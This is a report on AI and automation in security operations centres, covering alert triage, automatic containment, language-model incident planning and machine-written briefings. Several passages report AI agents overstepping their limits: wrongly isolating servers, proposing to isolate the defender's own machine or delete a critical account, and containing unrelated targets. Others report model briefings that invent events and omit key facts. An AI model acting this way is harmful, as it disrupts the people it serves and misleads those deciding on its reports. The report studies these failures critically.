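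People can miss attacks simply because attacks are rare. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people 300 emails to process in a simulated clerical job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Layman and Roden suggest that they may have found no clear drop in detection because attacks made up 14% of the alerts even in their harder condition. Successful attacks in the Illinois data were about a hundred times rarer than attacks in the 1% email condition, so the laboratory results may understate the problem in a real SOC.

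None of these experiments followed working analysts through a shift. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) came closer to real conditions in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, where they showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own SOC. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases, which is a useful baseline but doesn't show whether accuracy falls over a shift. A SOC could test this by planting staged attack alerts early and late in shifts, and after busy and quiet periods, then comparing how many its analysts catch.

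### How automation could help

The simplest remedy is to show analysts fewer harmless alerts, or to show them the likeliest attacks first. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested a way to do this without a language model or any training data. Their software scores each alert on five clues:

- how severe its detection rule is
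- how many alerts the same machine or user raised around the same time
- how many different rules those alerts came from
- how rare this type of alert is
- whether it recurs at regular intervals, as the monthly spreadsheet alert does

Across eight datasets, a weighted combination of the clues had an average AUROC of 0.92, which means it would typically rank a real attack alert above a harmless one 92% of the time. Severity alone scored 0.72. An analyst with time for 100 alerts would therefore probably find more attacks by starting at the top of the combined ranking than by sorting by severity. But no analysts took part, so the result doesn't show whether a better order leads them to judge each alert more carefully.

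Uetz and colleagues list claims from companies already using risk-based alerting that it cut alerts by 80% or even 800-fold, but describe these claims as anecdotal. Such figures mean little without the recall, which is the share of real incidents still detected.

Software could also group related alerts. The Illinois database break-in produced 1,101 alerts, which it could have presented as one case if it had recognised that they were related. However, wrongly dismissing that case would then have closed all 1,101 alerts.

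Software can also gather the evidence before an analyst opens the alert. This removes much of the repetitive searching, though it doesn't reduce the number of alerts. Two recent accounts report how much time analysts save.

### The AI companion and Elastic's own SOC

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou presented *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* at a workshop of the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2026. Two of the researchers worked as entry-level analysts in a university SOC, where they spent much of their time copying details between tools. They built an agent that searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses, identifies the affected device and drafts a report. It runs gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, on the SOC's own machines so that sensitive data doesn't leave the network.

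The two researchers then timed themselves on eight real tickets. They processed each ticket twice, once by hand and once with the agent, and alternated which came first. They report that the agent cut the time by about 40% on average. Adding up their published times gives 36%, and the order made a big difference:

| Order | By hand, average | With the agent, average | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
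| By hand first (4 tickets) | 15.9 minutes | 6.9 minutes | 56% |
| Agent first (4 tickets) | 10.4 minutes | 10.0 minutes | 4% |

Each method took less time on average when the researcher had already worked through the ticket with the other one. Comparing only first attempts removes that advantage. Those averaged 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the agent, a saving of 37%. But the two averages come from different tickets, four in each group, so one hard ticket could shift either average considerably. Banstola and colleagues also acknowledge that people who built a tool are likely to be faster with it than a newcomer. The result is encouraging for a first trial, but the researchers didn't test whether the agent left them more alert at the end of a shift.

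Elastic reports a much larger time saving in its own security team, from 30 minutes for a manual investigation to under 3 minutes. The process starts without AI. For alerts tied to an internet address, up to 16 prepared queries check whether the address belongs to known company infrastructure. If a query finds, for example, that an employee recently made a low-risk login from that address, the system closes the alert immediately. This check is predictable and takes little computing power, but it could also close an alert about an attacker working through that employee's laptop.

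More queries then collect background on the remaining alerts, including the user's job, recent logins and similar past cases, from over 20 sources. An agent reads the result and gives a verdict with "high" or "low" confidence. The system closes high-confidence false positives, usually within a minute of the alert. Everything else becomes a case, which specialised agents investigate before an analyst opens it.

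These are Elastic's own figures about a product it sells. The 30 minutes are an analyst's work, while the 3 minutes are the software's running time. If the software closes the alert, the analyst saves the full 30 minutes. If it opens a case, the analyst still has to spend time beyond the 3 minutes reading it and deciding. The times also don't measure how many attacks the software closes by mistake.

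### Where the fatigue can go instead

If analysts have to check every AI verdict, they replace one repetitive task with another. A ticket in the companion study shows what a proper check involves. The agent reported an attempted attack on a web server's database and recommended isolating the server. When told to look at the traffic, it found that the rule had been triggered by a request for an image with the word "Reverse" in its file name, and it changed its verdict to a likely false positive. An analyst who had only skimmed the first report might have taken a working server offline.

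Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox": as automation removes attacks, people become more likely to miss those that remain. Whether this applies to triage depends on which alerts the analyst reads. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, attacks made up 1% of the original queue and 16% of the alerts the system flagged, so an analyst who reads only the flagged alerts sees attacks much more often than before. But an analyst who checks the closed alerts is looking for 5 attacks among 9,410 alerts, or about one in 1,900. People are bad at finding such rare targets, and automation bias also makes them readier to accept the system's verdict.

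If software handles all the easy alerts, analysts also lose the quick closures that used to come between difficult investigations. Some may find the remaining work more interesting and others more tiring, but the experiments above didn't test this. Frequent "uncertain" verdicts, like those GPT-5 mini gave in the fixed workflow, clearly add work, because the analyst has to read the AI's report and then investigate anyway.

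The research so far does little to settle which effect is larger. In Ndichu and colleagues' review, only a small minority of the 87 core studies provided evidence from working SOCs. Most of the rest used public benchmarks, simulations or limited data.

### How much time a SOC would save

Hours of work are easier to estimate than fatigue. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts and an analyst needs 20 minutes to investigate each, or about 333 hours in total. If an AI system gives a verdict on every alert, an analyst checks each verdict in 3 minutes, and 200 alerts still need a full investigation, the checks take 50 hours and the investigations about 67. The total is then about 117 hours, 65% less than before.

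For *N* alerts, with *c* minutes per check, a share *u* that needs full investigation and *f* minutes per investigation, the total is:

hours = *N* × (*c* + *u* × *f*) / 60

The table shows the total for 1,000 alerts as checks get slower and more alerts need investigation.

| Time per check | 20% investigated | 50% investigated | 80% investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 117 hours | 217 hours | 317 hours |
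| 6 minutes | 167 hours | 267 hours | 367 hours |
| 10 minutes | 233 hours | 333 hours | 433 hours |

The SOC saves no time if each check takes 10 minutes and half the alerts still need investigation. If 80% need investigation, even 6-minute checks take more time than the AI system saves. Three minutes may be enough to read a summary and open one or two of the logs it cites, but probably not to repeat a search that the agent got wrong.

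These totals are also correct only if the remaining investigations take no longer than average, which is unlikely if the AI system has dealt with the easy alerts. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 alerts are easy and take 10 minutes each, while the other 200 are hard and take an hour each. The average is still 20 minutes, and the original workload is still 333 hours. If the system gives the right verdict on all the easy alerts and leaves the hard ones to analysts, the checks take 50 hours and the remaining investigations take 200 hours. The SOC then saves 25% of its workload instead of 65%.

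## Mitigations that run without a person

Software that only labels alerts can miss an attack or waste an analyst's time. If it also acts on its labels, a mistake can lock out an employee or take a service offline, but a correct label can stop an attack within seconds. At Capita, a playbook that isolated the first infected device as soon as the alert appeared would have done so more than four hours before the attacker moved to another machine.

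### The parts of a predefined mitigation

A predefined mitigation is a countermeasure that people specify in advance and software carries out without asking anyone. A full specification has six parts:

- The trigger is the alert or verdict that starts the mitigation.
- The conditions are further checks that must pass first, such as a second sign of attack or the absence of approved maintenance.
- The action is the change itself, such as blocking an address.
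- The scope limits which accounts or machines the action can affect, and how many.
- The expiry is the time after which the action lapses or a person has to renew it.
- The undo step restores the earlier state.

In an invented playbook for a suspected stolen account, the trigger is a login from a new device in a country where the employee has never worked, followed within ten minutes by a new rule that forwards her email to an outside address. The software then takes these steps:

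1. Check that the account belongs to an ordinary employee and that no travel record explains the login. If either check fails, send the alert to an analyst and stop.
2. End all the account's sessions and block new ones.
3. Force a password reset, so that the old password no longer works.
4. Query the account to confirm that both changes took effect, and call an analyst if they did not.
5. Notify the owner by text message and include the help desk's number. An email might reach the attacker instead.
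6. If the owner appeals, have the help desk verify her identity, remove the forwarding rule unless she created it, and restore her access with a new password. Record whether the login was hers.
7. If nobody appeals within four hours, pass the case to an analyst, who decides whether the block stays.

Step 2 is needed because an attacker who has stolen a live session may not need the password. Step 7 is the expiry. A firewall rule can reasonably expire by itself because internet addresses are reassigned, but letting a block on an account expire the same way could give the attacker another chance at it.

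A well-chosen trigger can make wrong automatic actions rarer. *A Practical Honeypot-Based Threat Intelligence Framework for Cyber Defence in the Cloud* (2025) describes a playbook that starts from honeypots, decoy machines that legitimate users have little reason to contact. When the SIEM creates an incident, a program extracts the source address, validates it, retrieves the current firewall rules and adds the address to them. It then logs whether the update worked and notifies the SOC. The design also supports rolling back the change.

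A language model can supply the verdict that triggers a playbook without influencing any of the playbook's steps. In a model-planned response, the model chooses the steps after the incident has begun. Either system can also only recommend steps, which a person then carries out or rejects. A team can rehearse a playbook and work out beforehand the worst it would do to an innocent user, whereas a model-planned response might include any command that the agent's tools accept.

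### What one wrong verdict costs

If a system wrongly labels legitimate activity as malicious, the damage depends on what happens next. The staff hours in this table are invented, but the differences between them are realistic.

| Action | How to undo it | Who notices a mistake | Staff hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag a device as suspicious | Remove the tag | Only the SOC | 0.1 |
| Quarantine an email | Release it | The recipient | 0.5 |
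| Disable an account | Re-enable it | One user, in every program she logs in to | 2 |
| Isolate a laptop | Reconnect it | One user, who may have no other computer | 4 |
| Isolate a production server | Reconnect it and restart whatever depends on it | Everyone who uses the service | 400 |
| Delete files | Restore a backup, if there is one | Anyone who needs the files | 8 with a backup, possibly no limit without |

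At a 1% error rate, 1,000 actions include 10 errors. Those errors waste one hour in total if the action is tagging, 20 hours if it is disabling accounts, and 4,000 hours if it is isolating production servers. An error rate that is acceptable for tagging could therefore be intolerable for isolating servers.

A mitigation that is easy to reverse can still be disruptive, and a permanent one may not be. Reconnecting a server is easy, but customers go without the service until that happens. Deleting a malicious attachment is permanent and may inconvenience nobody. Disruption also depends on the target, because disabling an account that a payroll program uses may stop the payroll, while disabling a clerk's account interrupts only that clerk's work.

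*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for an automated responder, sorts countermeasures into reversible and irreversible ones. The responder can isolate an email or end a session by itself, but needs a person's authorisation to wipe data or destroy a credential. Every proposed action comes with a script that reverses it, which an analyst can run with one click. Reversible actions can still be very disruptive, so the responder also tests each containment measure on a simulated copy of the network. The test is meant to catch mistakes such as quarantining the only working DNS server, the machine that translates website names into addresses. It depends on the copy including the systems that rely on that server.

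A simulation may also leave out the reason for unusual activity. In a hypothetical case in *SecODD* (2026), an agent detects files being renamed in bulk on an important server, a common sign of ransomware. It isolates the server, ends the server's sessions and freezes the account that the server's software runs under. The renaming was part of an approved migration, so the agent has taken down a service that customers use. *SecODD* proposes that the agent should lose its authority to act when it has no record of planned changes or repeatedly makes mistakes on the same kind of critical machine. It also proposes requiring two independent signs of ransomware before the agent contains anything, which would help here only if the migration did not produce both signs.

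### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Microsoft Defender, a widely used suite of security software, includes a feature called automatic attack disruption. According to Microsoft, the feature combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, then identifies and contains the accounts and machines the attacker controls. A single suspicious file is not supposed to trigger containment.

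Defender can block a suspicious device's communications or suspend a user's account. It can also "contain" a user, which restricts what that identity can do on protected devices but leaves the account enabled. Device isolation, which Microsoft still offers only as a preview, blocks most of a machine's network traffic but keeps its connection to security services. Isolation is time-limited, and staff can end it early. To reverse the other actions, a person selects the device or account in the incident view and releases or re-enables it, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*.

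Microsoft claims 99% or higher confidence for containment actions, based on its own production data. It defines confidence as the precision of its detectors, meaning the share of actions that were justified, so the figure does not cover attacks that the feature missed. Microsoft also decides which actions count as justified, using machine-learning outputs, signals from its other products and expert classification. If the same kind of model helps to start an action and later to grade it, some mistakes will be counted as successes. The company does run new detectors in audit mode before release, and then introduces them gradually.

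Microsoft gives a higher figure in a marketing article, where it says disruption begins only above "99.99% confidence in the presence of a cyberattack", but it does not explain the method. In the same article, it reports disabling and containing 120,000 compromised accounts in six months. If the percentages applied to those accounts, 99% would mean about 1,200 wrong actions and 99.99% would mean 12, a difference that would matter to a customer planning its help desk.

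The argument for accepting some errors is that automatic mitigations act faster than a person can. Microsoft says attackers can encrypt thousands of devices in under five minutes, and that its feature stops ransomware attacks in three minutes on average. It describes an attack in early 2024 on a company that had Defender on about 2,100 user devices and another vendor's product on about 1,000 servers. Microsoft says that in the second wave the attacker encrypted all the servers but less than 1% of the user devices. This is one case, chosen by the seller, and servers and user devices differ in more than their security software, but it shows why a company might not want to wait for a person to act.

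Customers can exclude accounts, devices and addresses from automatic containment, but Microsoft advises against it because an attacker could use the gap. The choice is hardest for critical assets such as domain controllers, the servers that manage logins across a network. Microsoft reports that in 40% of triggered incidents on these assets, information about the machine's importance led the product to act on signals that would otherwise have been too weak. The product had previously missed these attacks. But a mistake on these machines does the most damage, so acting on weaker evidence there is a reason to measure their error rate separately.

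Counting how often customers reverse an action can't replace that measurement. *Level up your defense* (eyalh, 2025), a post on Microsoft's security blog, reports that SOCs re-enabled disabled accounts in most cases after reviewing the incident. This is normal even after a real attack, because the owner still needs the account. In one example, 44% of the accounts were still disabled two weeks later. Microsoft took this to mean that nobody needed them, but some owners might have been away or might not have known whom to ask.

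Other software can undo a containment too early. Microsoft warns that a program that keeps every active employee's account enabled might reactivate a disabled account during an attack. A playbook therefore has to check more than once that its action is still in force.

### Blackpoint's identity agent

The security company Blackpoint Cyber monitors the clients of managed service providers, firms that run other companies' IT. In July 2026 it released an agent to contain stolen Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. The agent does this in under two minutes on average and 21 seconds at best (Blackpoint Cyber, 2026).

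A machine-learning filter first removes harmless activity. According to Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking*, the agent acts when its confidence passes a threshold for patterns such as suspicious logins and inbox rules. It suspends the account, forces a password reset, ends active sessions and records its reasons. Anything below the threshold goes to an analyst. This is close to the invented playbook above, except that it relies on the agent's confidence instead of fixed conditions.

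In an example Blackpoint Cyber uses to advertise the product, the agent reaches its threshold 4 seconds after detecting a login and suspends the account at 11 seconds. Sessions end and the reset follows at 18 seconds, and the human SOC is notified at 21 seconds, so an analyst can correct a mistake but cannot prevent it. To reverse a mistaken suspension, the customer contacts Blackpoint and an analyst re-enables the account. The company then investigates the cause and adjusts the model.

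Blackpoint Cyber says that the agent ran alongside its analysts before it was allowed to act alone. The company's *AI SOC That Acts in Seconds* claims "documented alignment" between the two on every class of threat the agent handles, but gives no agreement rate, number of cases or false-positive rate. Even a published agreement rate would have the weakness described earlier, that analysts and software can make the same mistake. The company also advertises 98% faster containment, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy.

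Blackpoint's descriptions of the training data don't match. Its press release mentions evidence from hundreds of breaches and data from nearly a million accounts, while its blog post from the same day mentions thousands of breaches and millions of accounts. More importantly, Blackpoint gives no error rate. It says that in 2025 it disrupted a compromised account every 18 minutes on average, or roughly 29,000 in the year. If an agent made that many suspensions and 1% were wrong, it would lock out about 290 legitimate users a year.

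Blackpoint has been more cautious about automatic containment for endpoints than for accounts. It is still validating the endpoint version, and its human analysts handle those cases for now.

### The Entra lockouts of April 2025

One weekend in April 2025, employees at many organisations could not log in after Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing accounts, flagged their credentials as leaked. One person affected published his own records in *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025). At 05:01 UTC, a Microsoft component called MACE Credential Revocation changed a date on his account, which invalidated his existing refresh tokens, the tokens that keep a user logged in. The component had appeared in his organisation's system less than a minute earlier.

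Microsoft traced the alerts to a mistake in its own logging. It had stored some users' refresh tokens, when it normally stores only information about the tokens. Cyber Security News reports that Microsoft invalidated those tokens as a precaution, which unintentionally generated alerts about compromised credentials. Microsoft said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to the tokens. Administrators could clear the warning by confirming that a user was safe.

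The timing, cause and scale of the incident remain unclear. Microsoft placed the false alerts between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on 20 April, but in the published log, the new component arrived on 19 April. Many administrators blamed that component, and TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that Microsoft gave customers differing explanations. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* refers to numerous organisations, while TechRadar cites one administrator with about half a dozen blocked accounts.

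Ordinary automation acted on a false signal for many customers on the same weekend, which didn't require a language model to misjudge anything. An average error rate doesn't show the risk of many errors happening at once. A product that wrongly locks out 300 users a year causes little trouble if it locks them out one at a time, but a great deal if it locks them all out before nine on a Saturday.

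Limiting the playbook's scope would help. For example, it could stop after disabling five accounts in an hour and require an analyst's approval to continue. But a real attacker may control more than five accounts, so the limit would slow the response to the attacks that spread fastest.

A faulty software update caused the far larger CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. *SecODD* cites the outage as evidence that security tools can interrupt services, but notes that it did not result from containment after a false positive.

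### Responses that a language model plans

Experts have to write playbooks and update them as attacks and systems change. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) describes an attempt to remove that work with a 14-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on ordinary hardware and trained on data from 68,000 incidents. Given the logs of a new incident, the system looks up details such as vulnerability numbers in outside databases, then generates several candidate actions. The same model simulates how the recovery would continue after each action. The system recommends the action with the shortest expected recovery time, and a human operator decides whether to use it.

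On logs from published incidents, Hammar and colleagues report recovery times up to 22% shorter than those of much larger general models. These times are estimates, because the incidents were already over. Hammar and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, longer planning can make the chance of recommending a hallucinated action arbitrarily small.

Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, extended the approach to an agent that revises its plan. Recovery is complete when six statements are true: the team has contained the attack, assessed its extent, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, hardened the system and restored service. The agent tries to minimise the total time

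*J* = Σ *c*(*s*, *a*)

where *c*(*s*, *a*) is the number of minutes that action *a* takes when recovery is in state *s*. The agent also predicts which alerts should follow. If the real alerts differ, another model, GPT-5.2, revises the guess about the attacker's tactics and the agent plans again. Gao and colleagues report recovery up to 23% faster than with leading general models, again on logs from published incidents.

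The model's simulation leaves out the damage an action can do, which is the harm that matters most when actions run unsupervised. Its instructions allow each of the six statements to change from false to true, but never back. An action that breaks a service the team has already restored is therefore counted only as the minutes it takes to perform. Both studies also used logs of real incidents, so they didn't test what the planners would do after a false alarm. One sample response in the second study includes wiping an infected server's hard drive, which may be right after ransomware but would be very damaging after a wrong verdict.

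*IRCopilot* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a system on practice machines instead of logs. The system divides the work among four language-model components, which plan the response, write commands, analyse the results and review the process. On a benchmark of 130 sub-tasks across 12 machines from training platforms, it completed 1.5 times as many sub-tasks as GPT-4 did alone, but only 1.14 times as many as o1, the strongest of the older models it was compared with. It also found traces that attackers had left in five real cases, though this tests investigation more than containment.

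*OpenSec* (2026) measured wrong containment directly, using 40 simulated incidents per model. It counted an incident as a false positive if the agent took at least one wrong containment action.

| Model | Incidents where it contained anything | Incidents with a wrong containment | Containments preceded by a check of trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% |
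| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% |

All the models identified the real threat when they acted, but they also contained unrelated targets. Sonnet 4.5 looks the most careful largely because it acted least often. In incidents where the model contained something, Sonnet 4.5 made a mistake 72% of the time, Gemini 3 77% and GPT-5.2 82.5%. In most cases the agent had not first fetched trusted evidence about the target. A playbook can enforce that step in ordinary code.

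The information a model receives also matters. *BlueSTAR* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, during an eight-minute attack on a test network. When the model received raw security events, it proposed 469 actions, of which 18 (3.8%) had the right target. It proposed isolating the defender's own machine 313 times, and 5 times it proposed deleting an account whose loss would have destroyed the network's certificate authority, the service that issues its digital credentials. The model could repeat the same mistake many times because the researchers only logged its actions and did not carry them out. The 3.8% therefore exaggerates how many separate mistakes it made, although a single one could still have disabled the defence.

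When the system received selected signals instead of raw events, it took four actions, each against the correct target. It revoked the attacker's certificate and deleted the attacker's account. This run cost less than a cent, compared with $31 for the first. Four correct actions against one attack are too few to estimate an error rate, and deleting an account is hard to reverse.

Even a correct action may fail to take effect. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested automated responders on a practice network and assumed that every defensive action succeeded. The researchers acknowledge that querying the network to check would have been more robust, although some actions switched machines off and made this difficult. Defensive actions also had unintended side effects, and the simulated users were among the biggest threats to the network's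 security. None of these planning studies let a model act on a working organisation's network.

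## Briefings written by language models

After a playbook isolates a laptop, somebody has to brief the head of IT, who is deciding whether to take the payroll system offline. A language model can draft that briefing in seconds, but the draft may describe events that never happened or leave out the event the decision depends on.

Language models can save time in writing incident briefings. Google (2024) estimated that writing a thorough incident summary by hand could take nearly an hour, and more complex communications several hours. Its staff wrote summaries 51% faster with generative AI, and the company said quality also improved. If "51% faster" means 51% less time, a one-hour summary would take about 29 minutes. If it means 51% more summaries per hour, it would take about 40 minutes.

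### Handover notes, management summaries and reports to regulators

A handover note passes an investigation from one analyst to the next. It needs exact times, machine names and account names, along with the searches the analyst has already run and the questions she hasn't answered. If the note doesn't mention that nobody has checked the other laptops in the accounts department, the day shift may assume somebody has.

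A management summary supports a decision. The head of IT needs to know whether the attacker reached the payroll system, how sure the team is, what it recommends, and what a shutdown would cost. Most of the detail in a handover note would only slow the decision.

An organisation may later have to defend what it reports to a regulator. Under UK data protection law, it must normally notify the ICO within 72 hours of learning about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It has to describe the breach, estimate how many people it affects if possible, and explain what it is doing about it. It can supply missing details later, so writing "not yet known" is better than presenting a guess as fact when the logs may disprove it.

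Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, interviewed 15 practitioners from eight organisations about what makes a good report on an alert, and derived 11 criteria from their answers. Readers wanted a clear conclusion with reasons, next steps in order of priority, the effect on the business, and an explanation suited to their own level of knowledge. They also wanted to know how the analyst had ruled out other explanations and where the investigation stopped. One data-center analyst complained that reports often just list the addresses that communicated, so the reader has to find out what those systems are for.

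Several of these criteria require information that security logs rarely contain, such as what a machine does for the business. A model that has only the logs must leave that information out or guess.

### How software turns logs into a briefing

The software first selects records, usually by machine, account and time. Any of these limits can exclude something important. A search of what the accounting laptop recorded overnight would miss an email that arrived the previous afternoon and anything that only the payroll server recorded.

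The selected records are often still too long for one prompt, so the software condenses them and splits them into chunks, as Anand and colleagues did for triage. The model can then summarise each chunk and summarise those summaries into one briefing. It may leave a successful login out of one chunk's summary because the login looks routine there, even though another chunk would have shown that it mattered. Merging similar lines can also lose information, for example by turning one failed login and one successful login into "two login attempts".

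To turn separate log lines into prose, the model has to use words such as "then" and "because", and each of these adds a claim about order or cause. If one machine records British Summer Time and another records UTC, the same moment appears in their logs at two times an hour apart, and the model may reverse the order of events unless a program has converted the times. If the records have a gap, the model may fill it with whatever usually happens in attacks of that kind.

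As a last step, some systems link each sentence of the briefing to log lines meant to support it. The model may also get this step wrong by citing a real line about the right machine that doesn't support the sentence.

### A briefing with four mistakes

In this invented log, the spreadsheet alert is a real attack.

| Line | Time | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 16:40 | Mail server | Delivered an email with a spreadsheet from an outside sender to J. Shaw |
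| 2 | Tue 02:14 | Accounts laptop | Excel started PowerShell under J. Shaw's account |
| 3 | Tue 02:15 | Accounts laptop | PowerShell connected to an outside address |
| 4 | Tue 02:31 | Payroll server | Login from the accounts laptop as J. Shaw failed |
| 5 | Tue 02:33 | Payroll server | Login from the accounts laptop as backup administrator succeeded |
| 6 | Tue 02:52 | EDR | Isolated the accounts laptop |

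A model might turn it into this briefing for the head of IT:

> Early on Tuesday, Excel started a command tool on an accounts laptop, which then contacted an outside address. The attack began when Ms Shaw opened a spreadsheet she had received by email on Monday. Antivirus software deleted the file. Our security software isolated the laptop, and an attempt to log in from the laptop to the payroll server then failed.

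The deletion by antivirus software is invented, since no line records a scan or a deletion. The head of IT might conclude that the laptop is clean and return it to Ms Shaw with the malicious file still on it.

The briefing omits line 5, which is the most important line in the log. The attacker got into the payroll server with an administrator account and had 19 minutes there before the EDR software isolated the laptop. That was long enough to copy data or set up another way in. The head of IT has read only about a failed attempt, so he will probably leave the payroll system running.

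The briefing also puts the failed login after the isolation, although the login happened 21 minutes earlier. This makes it look as if the isolation stopped the attacker from reaching the payroll server. The head of IT may decide that the response was fast enough, and perhaps nobody will investigate what the attacker did in the 38 minutes between lines 2 and 6.

Finally, the sentence about Ms Shaw is a guess stated as fact. The log records that the email arrived and that Excel started PowerShell, but not which file was open or who was using the laptop at 02:14. If the attacker already had remote access to the laptop, the team could spend the morning deleting copies of the email while that access stayed open. Ms Shaw's manager might also blame her for something she didn't do. The briefing should have listed the emailed spreadsheet as a possible source that nobody had confirmed.

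### Faithful, complete, correct and fluent

A briefing is faithful if the records support every claim in it. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, measure this as a share:

faithfulness = claims that the evidence supports / all claims in the briefing

By one count, the payroll briefing makes eight claims. The log supports five of them: Excel started a command tool, the laptop contacted an outside address, Ms Shaw received a spreadsheet on Monday, the security software isolated the laptop, and a login to the payroll server failed. It doesn't support the claims that Ms Shaw opened the file, that antivirus software deleted it, or that the login failed after the isolation. Faithfulness is therefore 5/8, or 63%. If the failed login and its timing count as one claim, the score is 4/7, or 57%. Scores are comparable only if the same method is used to split the text into claims.

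Completeness is the share of the facts the reader needs that the briefing includes. Deleting the three unsupported claims would raise faithfulness to 100%, but the briefing would still omit the successful login. Counting log lines would understate this omission, because the briefing covers five of the six. Completeness also depends on the reader, so a handover note needs to include line 3 even though a management summary can omit it.

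A faithful and complete briefing can still give the wrong verdict. If the company had hired testers to attack it that night without telling the SOC, the briefing could describe all six lines accurately and still say, wrongly, that a criminal was in the payroll server. An unfaithful claim may also turn out to be true. Ms Shaw may well have opened the file, but the briefing had no basis for saying so.

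How well a briefing reads does not show whether it is accurate. A sentence reporting a deletion that never happened can be as clear and grammatical as the sentences around it.

### How often the errors occur

The most direct evidence on incident summaries comes from *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), presented at a conference on usable privacy and security. Phan and colleagues report its finding that fully automatic summaries often omitted key details and introduced factual errors, while summaries produced with a person involved were more reliable. This is a reason to prefer human involvement, but Phan and colleagues give no error rates for either kind of summary.

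Hallucination rates have been published for a related task, summarising reports of software bugs. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2, an open model from 2024, summarise 80 reports from Mozilla's software projects under three headings: the steps that reproduce the bug, what happens, and what should happen instead. They instructed the model not to invent details and to write "Not specified" for anything missing from the report. Three of the researchers then independently labelled the results, with high agreement.

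One paper reports missing information in 47.9% of cases and fabricated content in 12.3%. Its abstract describes these as shares of summaries, but its main text refers to segments of summaries. If the figures are for segments, the share of whole summaries with at least one error could be higher.

Omissions (47.9%) were nearly four times as common as fabrications (12.3%). The length limits may explain part of this, because the model had at most 180 tokens for some summaries and 90 for others. A SOC that asks for a three-sentence briefing imposes a similar limit. However, these rates are not estimates for security briefings, because people write bug reports to explain something to other people, whereas security logs are much longer and contain mostly routine records. A newer model might also do better on both tasks. The study is more useful as evidence that instructing a model not to invent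 anything doesn't prevent it from doing so.

### Structured evidence and fixed templates

One way to reduce errors is to keep the raw logs away from the model. In DeepFaith, other software has already analysed the attack before the writing starts. It has built a graph of which program affected which file or machine, estimated the stage of the attack, and chosen a countermeasure. DeepFaith then produces the report in four steps:

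1. Ordinary code turns this analysis into short text fields. They contain the likely stage, the important times, relationships such as "this program opened that file", and the reason for the countermeasure.
2. The code puts the fields into a prompt that prohibits unsupported claims. It includes the confidence in the stage estimate, so that the model can use more cautious wording when the confidence is low.
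3. The model writes a summary, a timeline and an explanation of the countermeasure, in at most 256 tokens.
4. A checking program splits the text into claims and calculates the share that the fields support. If this is below 0.8, the model writes the report again.

Phan and colleagues tested the system on a practice network with staged attacks, using LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023. They compared the system with the same model given a plain prompt, the same model told to reason before writing, and a fixed template that ordinary code fills in. The invented events come from an analysis of 200 reports.

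| Method | Claims supported | Invented events | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 68% | 21.4% | 180 tokens |
| Reasoning first | 75% | 15.8% | 200 tokens |
| Fixed template | 72% | 5.2% | 120 tokens |
| DeepFaith | 92% | 6.1% | 130 tokens |

DeepFaith also did better on the order of events. Its times matched the evidence for 88% of events, compared with 60% for the plain prompt. Removing the time information from DeepFaith lowered this share to 74%, the largest drop from removing any one component. Code that sorts and labels the times before the model writes would probably have prevented the wrong order in the payroll briefing.

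The percentages in the table are hard to reconcile. The paper defines invented events and unsupported claims the same way, as claims that match nothing in the evidence, yet it reports 5.2% invented events and 28% unsupported claims for the template. It is also unclear how 28% of the template's claims could lack support when code copies them directly from the evidence. The paper doesn't explain how the software extracts claims or how the researchers normalised the error rates, so the large gap between DeepFaith and the plain prompt is more informative than any single percentage.

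DeepFaith also scores higher because it rewrites reports that score badly on faithfulness, which is the main measure in the evaluation. Without this check and rewrite, 86% of claims still had support, so most of the improvement over the plain prompt came from the structured evidence and the instructions.

The fixed template's reports contained slightly less invented information than DeepFaith's, but missing critical evidence accounted for an error rate of 22.5%. A template can report only what it has a field for. A template for the payroll case might have a field for "failed logins" and none for "successful logins from the infected machine". Once a team notices such a gap, adding the field for every future report is easier than correcting a language model, but the team can't prepare fields for an attack nobody expected.

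Headings that a language model fills in are also often called a template, but they protect much less. The bug-report summaries had fixed headings and still contained fabrications. Headings help a reader notice an empty section. If the payroll briefing had needed an entry under "Systems the attacker logged in to", the model might have included line 5, or at least written "not specified", which would have prompted the reader to ask.

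Even with structured evidence, the checker only compares the report with the earlier analysis, which may be wrong. In the paper's example, that analysis gives a 78% probability that the attacker is moving from one machine to another. If the attacker is doing something else, the checker would count a report that repeats the estimate as faithful and one that names the true stage as unfaithful. The 200 reports also came from attack scenarios, so they don't show how the system would describe a false alarm. If an earlier classifier mistook a finance script for an attack, the system could write a briefing that matches its evidence but describes an attack that never happened.

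### Links to log lines

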